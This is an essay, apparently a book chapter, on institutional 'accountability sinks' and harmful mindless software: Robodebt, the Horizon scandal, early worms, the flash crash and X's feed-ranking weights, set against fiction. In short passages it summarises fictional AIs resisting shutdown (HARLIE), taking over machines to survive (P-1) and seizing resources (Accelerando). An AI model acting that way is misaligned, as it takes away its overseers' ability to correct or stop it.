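Child's lawyer persuades the governor to sign a pardon. The state's message service returns it because the governor left out his routing number, and asks for a form signed by his superior. The service is also closed for the holiday weekend, and ICT in Education's *Dystopian visions* attributes the ending to an out-of-office reply.

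People make several of the worst mistakes in Dickson's story, although he blames the computers in its title. The clerk turns a sum of money into a crime, and in his covering note he asks his colleague how business is. The records official suspects a gangland killing because the name Stevenson vaguely reminds him of pirates and buried loot. The judge sensibly asks what happened to the victim, but nobody who tries to answer him talks to Child.

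A chain of offices catches more mistakes than a single office only if later offices investigate for themselves. Suppose that seven offices handle a case and each has an even chance of noticing a mistake. If every office investigates independently, the mistake gets past all seven once in 128 times. If the first office investigates and the other six trust its record, the mistake gets through half the time, and the file's seven approvals give people more confidence in the decision than one investigation justifies.

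### The wrong man and the right paperwork

Near the start of Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* (1985), an official swats a fly, which falls into a printer and changes the name Tuttle to Buttle. The government wants to arrest Harry Tuttle, a heating engineer, because he does repairs without filling in the forms. Armed police instead seize Archibald Buttle, a family man, in his living room at Christmas, and an official has his wife sign a receipt for him.

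Buttle dies under interrogation by Jack Lint, who denies that he got the wrong man. Lint says his colleagues delivered Buttle as the right man and he accepted him in good faith. He also thinks he couldn't have known about Buttle's weak heart, because he was reading Tuttle's file. Each excuse is plausible if Lint's job is only to process the person who matches the paperwork.

The ministry can correct a payment, but it has no procedure for admitting that it killed Buttle. It charges suspects for their own interrogation, so its clerks notice that they have billed the wrong account. One of them, Sam Lowry, takes a refund cheque to Buttle's widow, who asks what they have done with her husband's body. When Buttle's neighbour Jill Layton tries to report the wrongful arrest, officials send her from desk to desk for the proper stamps, and the ministry comes to regard her as a suspect too.

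In the BBC sketch show *Little Britain*, the clerk Carol Beer, played by David Walliams, listens to a customer's reasonable request, types for a while and replies with her catchphrase, "computer says no". In one sketch, a mother brings her five-year-old daughter to hospital to have her tonsils out, but Carol believes her screen, which shows that the girl is booked for a double hip replacement.

Carol may be unable to change the booking, but she plainly doesn't want to either. The computer lets her avoid an argument as much as it obstructs the customer. The audience laughs at her rudeness and has little reason to think about whoever gave her a system she couldn't overrule.

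### Who could have changed the decision?

These satires all depict what the economist Dan Davies calls an *accountability sink*. Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes this as a system that delegates decisions to a complex rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. The person affected can't reach anyone who can answer for the decision or change it.

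Today in the Markets' *Why accountability is an increasingly elusive endeavour* gives the example of an overbooked flight from which airline staff remove the passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer miles. The gate employee didn't make this rule and can't change it. Calling the chief executive wouldn't help, because she would say it was company policy.

In a much nastier case in 1999, the Dutch airline KLM found that 440 squirrels had arrived without the right papers. Airport staff put them through an industrial shredder, according to the New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024). It is hard to imagine anyone involved choosing this if the decision had been theirs alone.

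Davies proposes a "fundamental law", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that people are accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that standard, Carol Beer is accountable for her manners but probably not for the booking. Lint is accountable for Buttle's death, whatever was in the file, because he could have stopped the interrogation. In Dickson's story, the governor has the legal power to save Child but can't use it because a routing number is missing.

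Accountability sinks can also be useful. An airline employee who could freely choose which passengers to remove might pick those she disliked, or give in to whoever shouted loudest. 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* describes a couple who stop quarrelling about the dishes by taking alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up because it isn't the other's turn. The couple can keep the rota if they let the healthy one break it when something happens that it doesn't cover.

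Davies describes such systems without giving them a personality. Discussing *The Unaccountability Machine* on the New Books Network, he said that a system isn't conscious but has "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". This description is drier than Alexander's Moloch, but it prompts readers to ask which stimulus would produce a different response.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Satirists usually start with an accident, such as a swatted fly or a misread card. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the harmful calculation was government policy. From 2015 the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office held annual totals. When reported income didn't match the tax records and the recipient couldn't explain why, the scheme divided the annual total by the number of fortnights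 and treated the average as the person's earnings for each one.

Suppose, simplifying the real rules slightly, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reports no earnings and receives the full $500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in all.

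Dividing $26,000 by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight. On that figure, her benefit should have fallen by half of $900, or $450, in each fortnight when she claimed it. The scheme would demand 13 times $450, or $5,850, even though she owes nothing.

Now suppose a man claims benefit all year but hides $2,000 he earned in one fortnight. He wasn't entitled to anything in that fortnight, so he owes $500. But $2,000 spread over 26 fortnights is about $77 a fortnight, which is below the $100 threshold, so averaging shows no debt. The method is reliable for people with steady earnings, but people who move on and off benefits are unlikely to have them.

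Before Robodebt, officials had sometimes used averages, but they had usually checked with employers first. Robodebt saved money by making recipients find the evidence, sometimes payslips from several years earlier. People who never saw the letter could end up with a debt, just like those who ignored it.

Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a decision might have set a precedent. It kept using the method on everyone else, so an appeal could correct one person's debt without changing the rule behind it. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

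### The shortfall on the screen

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, harmed fewer people, but many of them went to prison. From 1999, Fujitsu supplied it to branches run by subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed shopkeepers. Bugs made money appear to be missing. The Post Office held the subpostmasters liable for these shortfalls and could prosecute them itself. About 1,000 people were convicted over 16 years, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and the inquiry found a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides.

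Horizon had no button for a subpostmaster to dispute a shortfall. He could only pay it immediately or accept it as a debt to settle later, much as people in *Autofac* could use the form to complain about the milk but not about the deliveries. If he rang the helpline, staff often told him that nobody else was having trouble. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. The prosecutor, the jury and the judge could all rely on the same faulty ledger, as Dickson's officials relied on the same card.

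*Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama that ITV broadcast in the first week of January 2024, shows this in two scenes. Early on, the subpostmistress Jo Hamilton follows the helpline's instructions and watches her shortfall double on the screen. Later, a former subpostmaster, Alan Bates, invites subpostmasters from around the country to a village hall, where they discover that they were all told the same lie, that they were the only one with a problem. The writer, Gwyneth Hughes, conveys the threat through Hamilton's fear at the numbers, without giving the software a voice, and uses the meeting to connect the separate accounting disputes.

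More than 10 million people watched it that week, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Within days, more than a million had signed a petition to strip Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, of an honour, and she gave it up. The prime minister promised a law to clear the subpostmasters, and Parliament passed it in May. Appeal courts had overturned 93 convictions by the time of the broadcast. The new law had quashed 611 more by 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026).

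Parliament passed a law that quashed every conviction meeting its criteria, without a court reviewing each one, and ministers accepted that this might clear a few guilty people. For people who had already waited up to twenty years, this blunt rule was far better than careful case-by-case review.

This is probably the strongest example of a drama making an institutional failure visible, but the drama did not reveal the facts. *Computer Weekly* had reported on Horizon since 2009, a High Court judge had found in 2019 that the system had serious bugs, and a public inquiry had been hearing evidence since 2022. Even the police operation goes back further than the usual account suggests. *Computer Weekly*'s "Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation" says the operation began in May 2024, after the drama "triggered public anger", but also reports that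 the Home Office had been funding it since 2023. The drama turned a scandal that many people had vaguely heard of into one that ministers could not leave to the ordinary appeals process in an election year.

### Heroes, culprits and the unfinished report

Hughes gave viewers a patient hero in Bates, a lovable victim in Hamilton and recognisable opponents in Vennells and her colleagues. The petition suggests that this mattered, because its signatories targeted one executive rather than the legal presumption about computers or the Post Office's power to prosecute. But television documentaries had already introduced the public to Bates and the other subpostmasters, with far less effect. Heroes and culprits may have been necessary, but the drama's effect also depended on the acting, a huge audience and evidence that ministers could already act on.

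After victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme won in court, the government agreed to refund the money and a royal commission investigated the scheme, without a television hit to prompt them. Drama is one way to get an institution's attention, and British subpostmasters needed it partly because their own court victory had left them with so little. Most of their £58 million settlement in 2019 went on legal costs.

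The Robodebt commission found both individuals and institutions at fault. In its 2023 report, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet left this out. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. She also criticised a public service too anxious to please ministers, and in a sealed chapter she referred several people for possible legal action. Nobody had set out to bill people for money they didn't owe, but some of those responsible had been warned and carried on. This fits Vaughan's account of institutional drift at NASA, though in this case the officials also ignored legal advice.

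The Horizon inquiry has not yet published its full findings. Its chairman, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published a first volume in July 2025 on the victims and their compensation. According to City AM, he found that Fujitsu employees had known about the bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. The Independent reports that he also found that some senior people at the Post Office did know the original system could make errors. The remaining five volumes will cover how it happened. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that he was still "some months away" from finishing. He must first warn the people and organisations he intends to criticise, and he refuses to publish the volumes one by one because readers need to consider the events together. According to a BBC report cited in UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*,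 the volumes are expected early in 2027.

Nigel Railton, who chairs the Post Office, has said that the scandal was "not one event" and that many people made harmful choices over two decades. The law firm Freeths takes a similar view in *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), adding that the Post Office noted the money it gained from subpostmasters instead of asking why so many accounts were wrong. This description is fair, but spreading the blame so widely is also convenient for an organisation, just as oil companies might like a novel that blames humanity in general. Railton did, however, apologise without reservation.

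The police are investigating whether some of the choices were crimes. Georgia Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that in November 2026 they were concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest, and had interviewed 12 of the suspects under caution. Prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge anyone. The drama could not have portrayed that many people in speaking roles, and viewers who remember Vennells may not know how wide the investigation is.

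The victims have since had to deal with another bureaucracy. By the end of January 2026 the compensation schemes had paid out about £1.44 billion, but The Justice Gap reports that 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. The government aims to make a fixed-sum offer within 30 days, but was taking 143 on average. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing. In June, MPs urged it to make an interim payment immediately, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

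Another 174 people had not answered letters from the Ministry of Justice asking for information it needed to decide whether to quash their convictions. A lawyer for some of the victims told the MPs that many were too traumatised and mistrustful to deal with official letters. The ministry is trying to help them, but its procedure depends on replies from people whom an earlier official procedure convicted of crimes they didn't commit.

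## How has fiction treated harmful software that has no mind?

Horizon did harm because managers and prosecutors believed its figures. Software can also do harm more directly, with nobody operating it, by copying itself between machines or trading with other software. A program that only follows instructions is hard to build a novel around, because it has no motives and can't be persuaded. Novelists who have written about such programs have mostly focused on the mind of the programmer or eventually given the program a mind of its own.

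### A garbled copy

David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) includes both a conscious AI and a harmful program with no mind. The main story is about the AI, HARLIE, who is trying to stop his owners from switching him off. Steven Bellovin's post *Re: Viruses DO belong here!* (1992) quotes a passage in which one character tells another about a program called VIRUS. VIRUS runs on a computer with a telephone link and dials numbers at random until another computer answers. It copies itself to the second computer, erases itself from the first and starts dialling again. Its author also wrote a program called VACCINE, which he charged for.

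Then a bad telephone line garbles one copy, which loses the order to erase itself. While the order works, a single VIRUS moves around the network. Without the order, each successful call adds an infected machine, and the number grows by doubling, like the factories at the end of *Autofac*.

The programmer is a crook, but the worst harm comes from a mutation caused by noise on the line, which does nothing for his business. The computer scientist Spafford writes in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) that the mutation also stops VACCINE from working. Gerrold described a harm that the programmer neither intended nor could undo, but used it only as a subplot. Spafford notes that the second edition left out this subplot, so VIRUS was evidently far less essential to the book than HARLIE.

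Gerrold wasn't the first to use the name. Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, found a program called VIRUS in Gregory Benford's story "The Scarred Man", from May 1970. Benford's program has a human schemer, Sapiro, behind it too.

### Brunner's tapeworm

John Brunner made a mindless program far more important in *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). His hero, Nick Haflinger, has escaped from a secret government school for gifted children and survives by rewriting his identity in the computer network the authorities use to run the United States. The network contains "tapeworms", programs made of segments spread across many machines. If someone removes one segment, the others replace it.

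People release these tapeworms for ordinary human reasons. A man Nick has insulted sends one to cut off utilities to the church where Nick is posing as a pastor. Nick writes another to stop the government from listening to Hearing Aid, a confidential telephone service. His last and largest tapeworm makes the secrets of officials and corporations available to everyone, and sends the details of each crime to the people it hurt most. An expert tells his superior that nobody can kill this tapeworm "short of demolishing the net".

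A plot can therefore centre on a program that merely runs, if some people want it to run and others want to stop it. Nick gives the worm its purpose, and the government opposes it. Most readers will be glad that nobody can switch the worm off, because it does what Nick intended.

Brunner noticed the danger in this. Nick boasts that the worm adds to itself automatically and that he no longer knows exactly what is in it. That would alarm an engineer, but in the novel the worm works anyway. Gerrold's few paragraphs about a garbled copy are closer to what happened when people built such programs.

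### A hundred dead machines at Xerox

Shoch and Hupp (1982), two engineers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, took the word "worm" from Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider*. They had thought of their idea in terms of the horror film *The Blob* until a colleague pointed out the novel. *The "Worm" Programs* describes programs that spread across idle office computers at night to do useful work, such as testing the network or drawing animations. A worm could take over a computer only if the computer was idle and accepted a request to restart.

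One evening they left a small worm running on a few machines as a test. By morning dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself and crashed it again. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which ones still had a working piece of the worm.

Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted as it moved and could no longer start properly. The surviving segments kept looking for a healthy machine to add and crashed each one they tried. Shoch and Hupp never confirmed this, but it is close to what Gerrold had imagined ten years earlier. The important difference is that they had worried about losing control and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a message across the network that halted every worm, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

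They also found that a worm could grow even when every part of it was working correctly. For example, suppose a worm occupies two machines and someone briefly disconnects the cable between them. Each half gets no reply from the other, treats it as crashed and starts a replacement on another machine, with no way to detect that the other half is doing the same. When the cable is reconnected, the worm occupies four machines instead of two.

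Shoch and Hupp knew that their worm had no mind, yet they described it as "hungrily looking for new segments" and its hidden pieces as "desperately trying to replicate". The metaphors didn't affect their remedy. They wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", that could shut down any worm that grew past a set limit, and they made the segments exchange more information. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

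### One copy in seven

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's judgment in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate the weakness of network security. He designed the worm to spread widely while using little computer time, so that nobody would notice it.

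To keep copies from piling up on any one machine, the worm checked whether a computer already had one before copying itself. If the computer answered yes, the worm usually moved on. But Morris realised that a programmer could protect a computer by making it always answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh yes. He expected people to restart their machines every week or two, which would clear out the extra copies.

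Whether this works depends on how often the worm checks. If an infected computer gets seven checks a week, it picks up one extra copy a week, and the next restart removes it. At seven checks an hour, it picks up 168 extra copies a week. The extra copies also run checks, so the real growth would be faster. Morris badly underestimated the rate, and machines around the country slowed down or crashed under the load.

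When he saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Shoch and Hupp could stop their worm with a message because they had prepared a way to do so and their network still worked.

The GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. The GAO added that a few changes to the program could have made it much more destructive.

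At his trial and on appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit held that it only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Knobe's chairman knew that his programme would harm the environment, whereas Morris had tried to avoid overloading the machines and got a number wrong. But he had also chosen to break into them, so he doesn't fit very well as either a villain or an innocent bungler.

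Morris's mother told reporters that Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* was one of the most tattered books in his room. In the Los Angeles Times article *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*, Brunner said he didn't think Morris was a scoundrel. He blamed the people who had built a secretive computerised society "out of sheer greed crossed with ignorance". He also said that computers "will stick with what they were told to do". That describes Morris's mistake better than the plot of Brunner's novel, where the hero's program does what the hero intends.

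### A program that wakes, and a programmer who dies

*The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), by Thomas J. Ryan, begins like a story about a worm, and Shoch and Hupp recommended it to their readers. In 1974 a Canadian student, Gregory Burgess, writes a program that can get into other computers and spread. The program becomes conscious, takes over more machines to survive, and goes looking for Burgess.

Making P-1 conscious makes the novelist's job much easier. Copying is the same event repeated, but a creature that wants to live and is searching for its creator can have setbacks, secrets and conversations. Consciousness also changes the danger, because people have to fight P-1 or come to terms with it, whereas a worm that grows because of a badly chosen number can be fixed by changing the number. Peter Watts's *Starfish* shows that Ryan had another option, since the trained system in that novel does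 harm without becoming conscious.

The program in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006) is not conscious. A daemon is a program that runs in the background and waits for some event. Matthew Sobol, a rich game designer dying of brain cancer, created the one in the novel. It scans news websites, and when a report of his death appears, it starts the first of his plans. Two programmers who had worked for him die in traps he prepared. Later news reports trigger further steps. The program recruits followers through Sobol's online games, pays them and gives them tasks, many of which mean little on their own. When it talks to people by telephone, it often requires yes-or-no answers because it can't process much else.

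*Daemon* is arguably not a villain story in the usual sense. The detectives can identify the murderer, Sobol, almost at once, but this doesn't help them because he is already dead, and they can't threaten or persuade his program. The program responds only to certain words appearing on certain pages, so a false report of Sobol's death would presumably have triggered it too. Stopping the villain can't end the killing the way disconnecting HAL does in *2001*, because the killing is set off by the villain's death.

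But Sobol chose his victims, wanted them dead and wrote the instructions that killed them. He also appears in recordings he made for the people he expected to investigate him. *Daemon* is therefore still a villain-centred story, even though its villain is dead. Some of his recruits are vicious enough to serve as villains in the action scenes.

Sobol also plans implausibly well. Anyone who writes rules for events after his own death will fail to foresee some of them, as the designers of *Autofac*'s complaint form failed to foresee the word "pizzled", but Sobol's rules nearly always fit. Suarez explains the mechanism carefully and shows how much a simple trigger can do, but the suspense depends on a planner who thought of everything. The story would have been much closer to the Morris worm if the triggers had misfired and killed people Sobol had never heard of.

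### Companies that own one another

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the software is a set of companies. Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away, sets up thousands of them, run by scripts, with other companies as their directors. They pass property among themselves so quickly that the lawyers pursuing him can't work out whom to sue.

This removes the remaining safeguard against automated firms, which was that a court could order the owner to stop. If company A belongs to company B, which belongs to company C, which belongs to company A, there is no final owner to receive the order. Such a loop is harder to set up under real law than in Stross's fiction. Since 2008, for example, British law has required every company to have at least one human director, though a person who has signed on as director of ten thousand companies may not know what any of them does.

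Stross's mindless companies eventually develop minds. The novel covers three generations of the Macx family, and by the end, superhuman minds descended from such software run an economy that ordinary people can't take part in. These minds break up the inner planets to build more computers. They mostly don't hate people, who are just in the way. The early chapters, which are often very funny, are about accumulated delegation and a legal loophole, but by the later ones the family has superhuman minds to run from.

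### The crash in the novel and the crash in the market

Robert Harris built *The Fear Index* (2011) around a real event, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Alexander Hoffmann, a physicist who runs a hedge fund in Geneva, has written a trading program called VIXAL-4 that predicts markets by measuring fear. The program begins to act on its own, arranging frightening events in Hoffmann's life, learning from his reactions and profiting from the panic in the market. He burns down its computers, but it keeps trading from somewhere else.

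The real crash had no such opponent. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report by the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, share indices were already down more than 4% on the day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. At 2.32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. It was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed.

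*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes regulators as saying that the company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". Volume was a proxy for how much a large seller could sell without pushing the price down, since heavy trading usually means there are many buyers. The proxy stopped working because high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold very little, began passing the same contracts back and forth.

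As a simplified example of the feedback, suppose other trading is steady at 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands ten times within the minute.

1. In the first minute the volume is 10,000, so in the second minute the program sells 9% of that, or 900 contracts.
2. Those 900 contracts change hands ten times, which adds 9,000 to the volume and brings it to 19,000.
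3. In the third minute the program sells 9% of 19,000, or 1,710 contracts. They add 17,100, and the volume reaches 27,100.
4. In the fourth minute the program sells 2,439 contracts, although no new long-term buyer has appeared.

Each contract sold leads to 0.9 more sales in the next minute, so sales climb towards 9,000 a minute, ten times the starting rate. If each contract changed hands twelve times instead of ten, each sale would lead to 1.08 more, and sales would grow without limit. If nobody resold the contracts, sales would level off just below 1,000 a minute. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45, or about 2,700 a minute. It did not take price into account, so the falling price did not slow its selling.

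Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that the E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in the last 14 seconds of that period but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

Another automatic rule ended the fall. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose. Shares took longer to settle. In the 20 minutes after 2.40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. By 3.08 most prices were back to normal.

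Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency trading programs kept trading in the same pattern when prices fell. These programs and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The programs followed different rules, and the trouble came from how they reacted to one another, so this isn't correlated failure.

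The selling program can't be the whole explanation either. It sold more than half of its contracts in the several minutes after the pause, while prices were rising. Kirilenko and colleagues list other studies that found signs of trouble in the hours before the crash, or argued that the usual link between futures and share prices had broken down.

People still looked for a villain. Daly recalls that before the official report, people generally thought high-frequency traders had plotted something. When the report blamed a clumsy sell order instead, WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the selling program "the face of evil behind the crash", probably as a joke. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing large orders to mislead other traders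 and cancelling them before anyone can accept. The authorities said he had contributed to the crash, and he may have, but he had also spoofed on many other days when the market didn't crash.

By then, regulators had long since extended automatic trading pauses to the shares of individual large companies. They did so in June 2010, before they had finished working out what had happened. A pause works even if nobody knows who started the fall, or if nobody meant to start it.

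## What happens when an actor plays a recommendation algorithm?

Unlike the trading programs in the flash crash, which reacted to one another, the program that orders a social media feed reacts to the people who use it. It mostly uses *engagement ranking*, ordering posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. Because such a program has no face, voice or opinion of anyone, several film-makers have cast an actor to play it.

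### Two posts and a sum

X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in August 2026, including the numbers that rank the posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, explains the main step. For every post that might appear, a model makes about sixty predictions about the user, such as the probability of a like, a reply or a report. The program multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

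score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

Social Media Today lists some of the weights, citing a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. A like counts 0.5, a repost about 1, a reply about 5 and copying the link about 20. Tapping "not interested" counts −43 and reporting the post −234.

Suppose two posts compete for the top of a user's feed. In one, a nurse explains how to treat a burn, and most people who see it are glad they did. The other insults everyone who lives in the user's city. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's.

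| Action | Weight | Chance for the nurse's post | Points | Chance for the insult | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.4% | −0.172 |
| Total | | | 0.107 | | 0.248 |

The insult ranks well above the nurse's post, although the user is five times as likely to like the nurse's post and four times as likely to reject the insult. If a reply had a weight of 1 instead of 5, the nurse's post would rank first, with a score of 0.067 to the insult's −0.072. The order changes at a reply weight of about 3. The insult can rank first because of the weight someone chose, even if nobody at the company prefers insults.

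The weights apply to predictions about one user, so some people were wrong to conclude from the −234 that a single real report cancels hundreds of real likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that rare actions get larger weights partly because their probabilities are so small. Negative feedback can still change the result. If the user often rejects insults and the model raises the predicted chance of "not interested" from 0.4% to 0.8%, the insult's score drops to 0.076 and it loses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 version for this reason, but said simpler controls would be far better.

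After the sum, X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which would leave the insult ahead at 0.186. It also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. If the nurse and the user followed each other, her post would score 0.257 and narrowly beat the insult, even if the insult kept its full score.

X keeps changing the weights. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, 27 times that of a like, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. By August 2026 it was ten times that of a like. The newest reading, from December 2026, is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, a user who goes through every release with an AI model. It puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, but doesn't give the weight of an ordinary reply. If that is still 5, the insult still scores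 higher, 0.205 to 0.136, but by about half its earlier margin.

The December code also checks for labels on posts that push people to reply. A post with such a label gets no points for predicted replies, which would lower the insult's score to −0.195. Mick thinks the rule is probably in force but couldn't confirm it, because one switch isn't in the public code. Even if it is in force, a post that makes people furious without asking them for anything might not get the label.

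In October, Elon Musk announced models that better predict how long someone will spend on a post and whether they will finish it. That might help the nurse. But *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, in Tom's Guide, points out that an outrageous claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can, so reading time is also a proxy.

### Three AIs in a control room

Jeff Orlowski's documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) alternates between interviews with former technology employees and scenes about a fictional family. The actor Vincent Kartheiser plays three AIs, responsible for engagement, growth and advertising, who watch over a teenager called Ben from a control room. When Ben tries to give up his phone for a week, they win him back with a notification about his former girlfriend's new relationship. They sell his attention to advertisers between videos, and they feed him material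 from a political movement called the Extreme Center until he goes to a protest, where the police arrest him.

The division into three works well as an explanation because platforms do pursue these goals separately, and the goals can conflict. On X, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one system ranks the posts, another rearranges them so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones, and suggestions of accounts to follow go in the sixth position. Those are roughly the jobs of Kartheiser's three characters. X's counterpart to the life-size model of Ben in the control room is a set of learned numbers stored for each user, which the system combines with the user's recent activity.

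Orlowski's mistake is to show the algorithm scheming. His AIs discuss Ben, worry about losing him and plan how to get him back. X's program gathers a few thousand posts, scores them, picks 50 and shows about 35, and it does this for everyone. It may well put the former girlfriend's news at the top of Ben's feed, but only because the model predicts that he will tap on it. One of Kartheiser's AIs asks whether the feed is good for Ben, and the others dismiss the question. This puts them in the position of Knobe's chairman, who knows about the harm and doesn't care. X's scoring formula has no term for whether a post is good for Ben. If a post makes him miserable, the score falls only if he becomes more likely to reject, mute, block or report something, or less likely to respond in the ways that earn points.

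Some viewers didn't see the characters as machines. The technology journalist Casey Newton described the three as sociopaths working inside a social network, a reasonable reading of what is on screen, because three men in a room look like employees. The real employees, who choose the algorithm's weights, are missing from these scenes.

Facebook responded in October 2020 with a seven-point statement, *What "The Social Dilemma" Gets Wrong*. It accused the film of making social media a scapegoat for difficult social problems and complained that Orlowski had not interviewed current employees. The company wrote that its algorithm was not "mad" and only kept the service relevant, much as Netflix uses an algorithm to decide who should see *The Social Dilemma*. It also denied rewarding its feed teams for increasing the time people spent on Facebook. As evidence, it cited a 2018 change that prioritised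 "meaningful social interactions" and cut use by 50 million hours a day.

The criticism of Netflix was fair, but the 2018 change turned out to be a poor example. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. They showed that Facebook had carried out the change by assigning one point to a like, five to an emoji reaction or a simple reshare, and thirty to a substantial comment. Facebook's researchers warned that false and angry material did especially well under this system, and European political parties told the company that they had begun to post more attacks because of it.

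Facebook had therefore accepted that people would spend less time on the site, as it said, but it had replaced one measure of engagement with another. The documents show that people inside the company knew about a side effect and that their superiors were slow to act, though Facebook later weakened the formula for some political and health posts. They don't support Orlowski's picture of a system that plots against teenagers. A dramatist who wanted an accurate scene could have set it in one of the company's meetings.

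Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since begun to personify the algorithm itself. Its announcement *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (October 2026) promises "an algorithm you can actually talk to". Users write what they want to see more or less of, and a language model helps to adjust the feed within the same session. Critics of engagement ranking have long asked for something like this, because it lets people state preferences that their clicks may not reveal. But Meta combines these requests with what it infers from likes, viewing and thousands of other signals, and doesn't say in the announcement which counts for more when they conflict. If the algorithm seems friendly and takes requests, users could think it has agreed to them.

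### The basketball villain and the restaurant app

*Space Jam: A New Legacy* (2021) is a plain villain story. Don Cheadle plays Al-G Rhythm, an AI at the film studio Warner Bros. who resents getting no credit for his ideas. When the basketball player LeBron James, playing himself, turns down one of those ideas, Al-G traps James and his son inside the studio's computers and makes them play for their freedom. They win, and Al-G is gone. A jealous studio executive could replace him with hardly a change to the dialogue, because the plot never depends on what Al-G predicts about an audience or what he has been told to maximise.

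The series *Mrs. Davis* (2023), by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, starts with what seems a far more capable villain. Most of humanity takes advice from an algorithm called Mrs. Davis. Simone, a nun played by Betty Gilpin, wants it switched off, and it agrees to shut down if she completes a quest for the Holy Grail. The algorithm has no body, and no single actor plays it. Its users wear earpieces and repeat its words aloud, so a stranger may suddenly address Simone in its patient, helpful manner. This is a cleverer solution than Kartheiser's control room, because the audience sees that the system acts through the people who use it.

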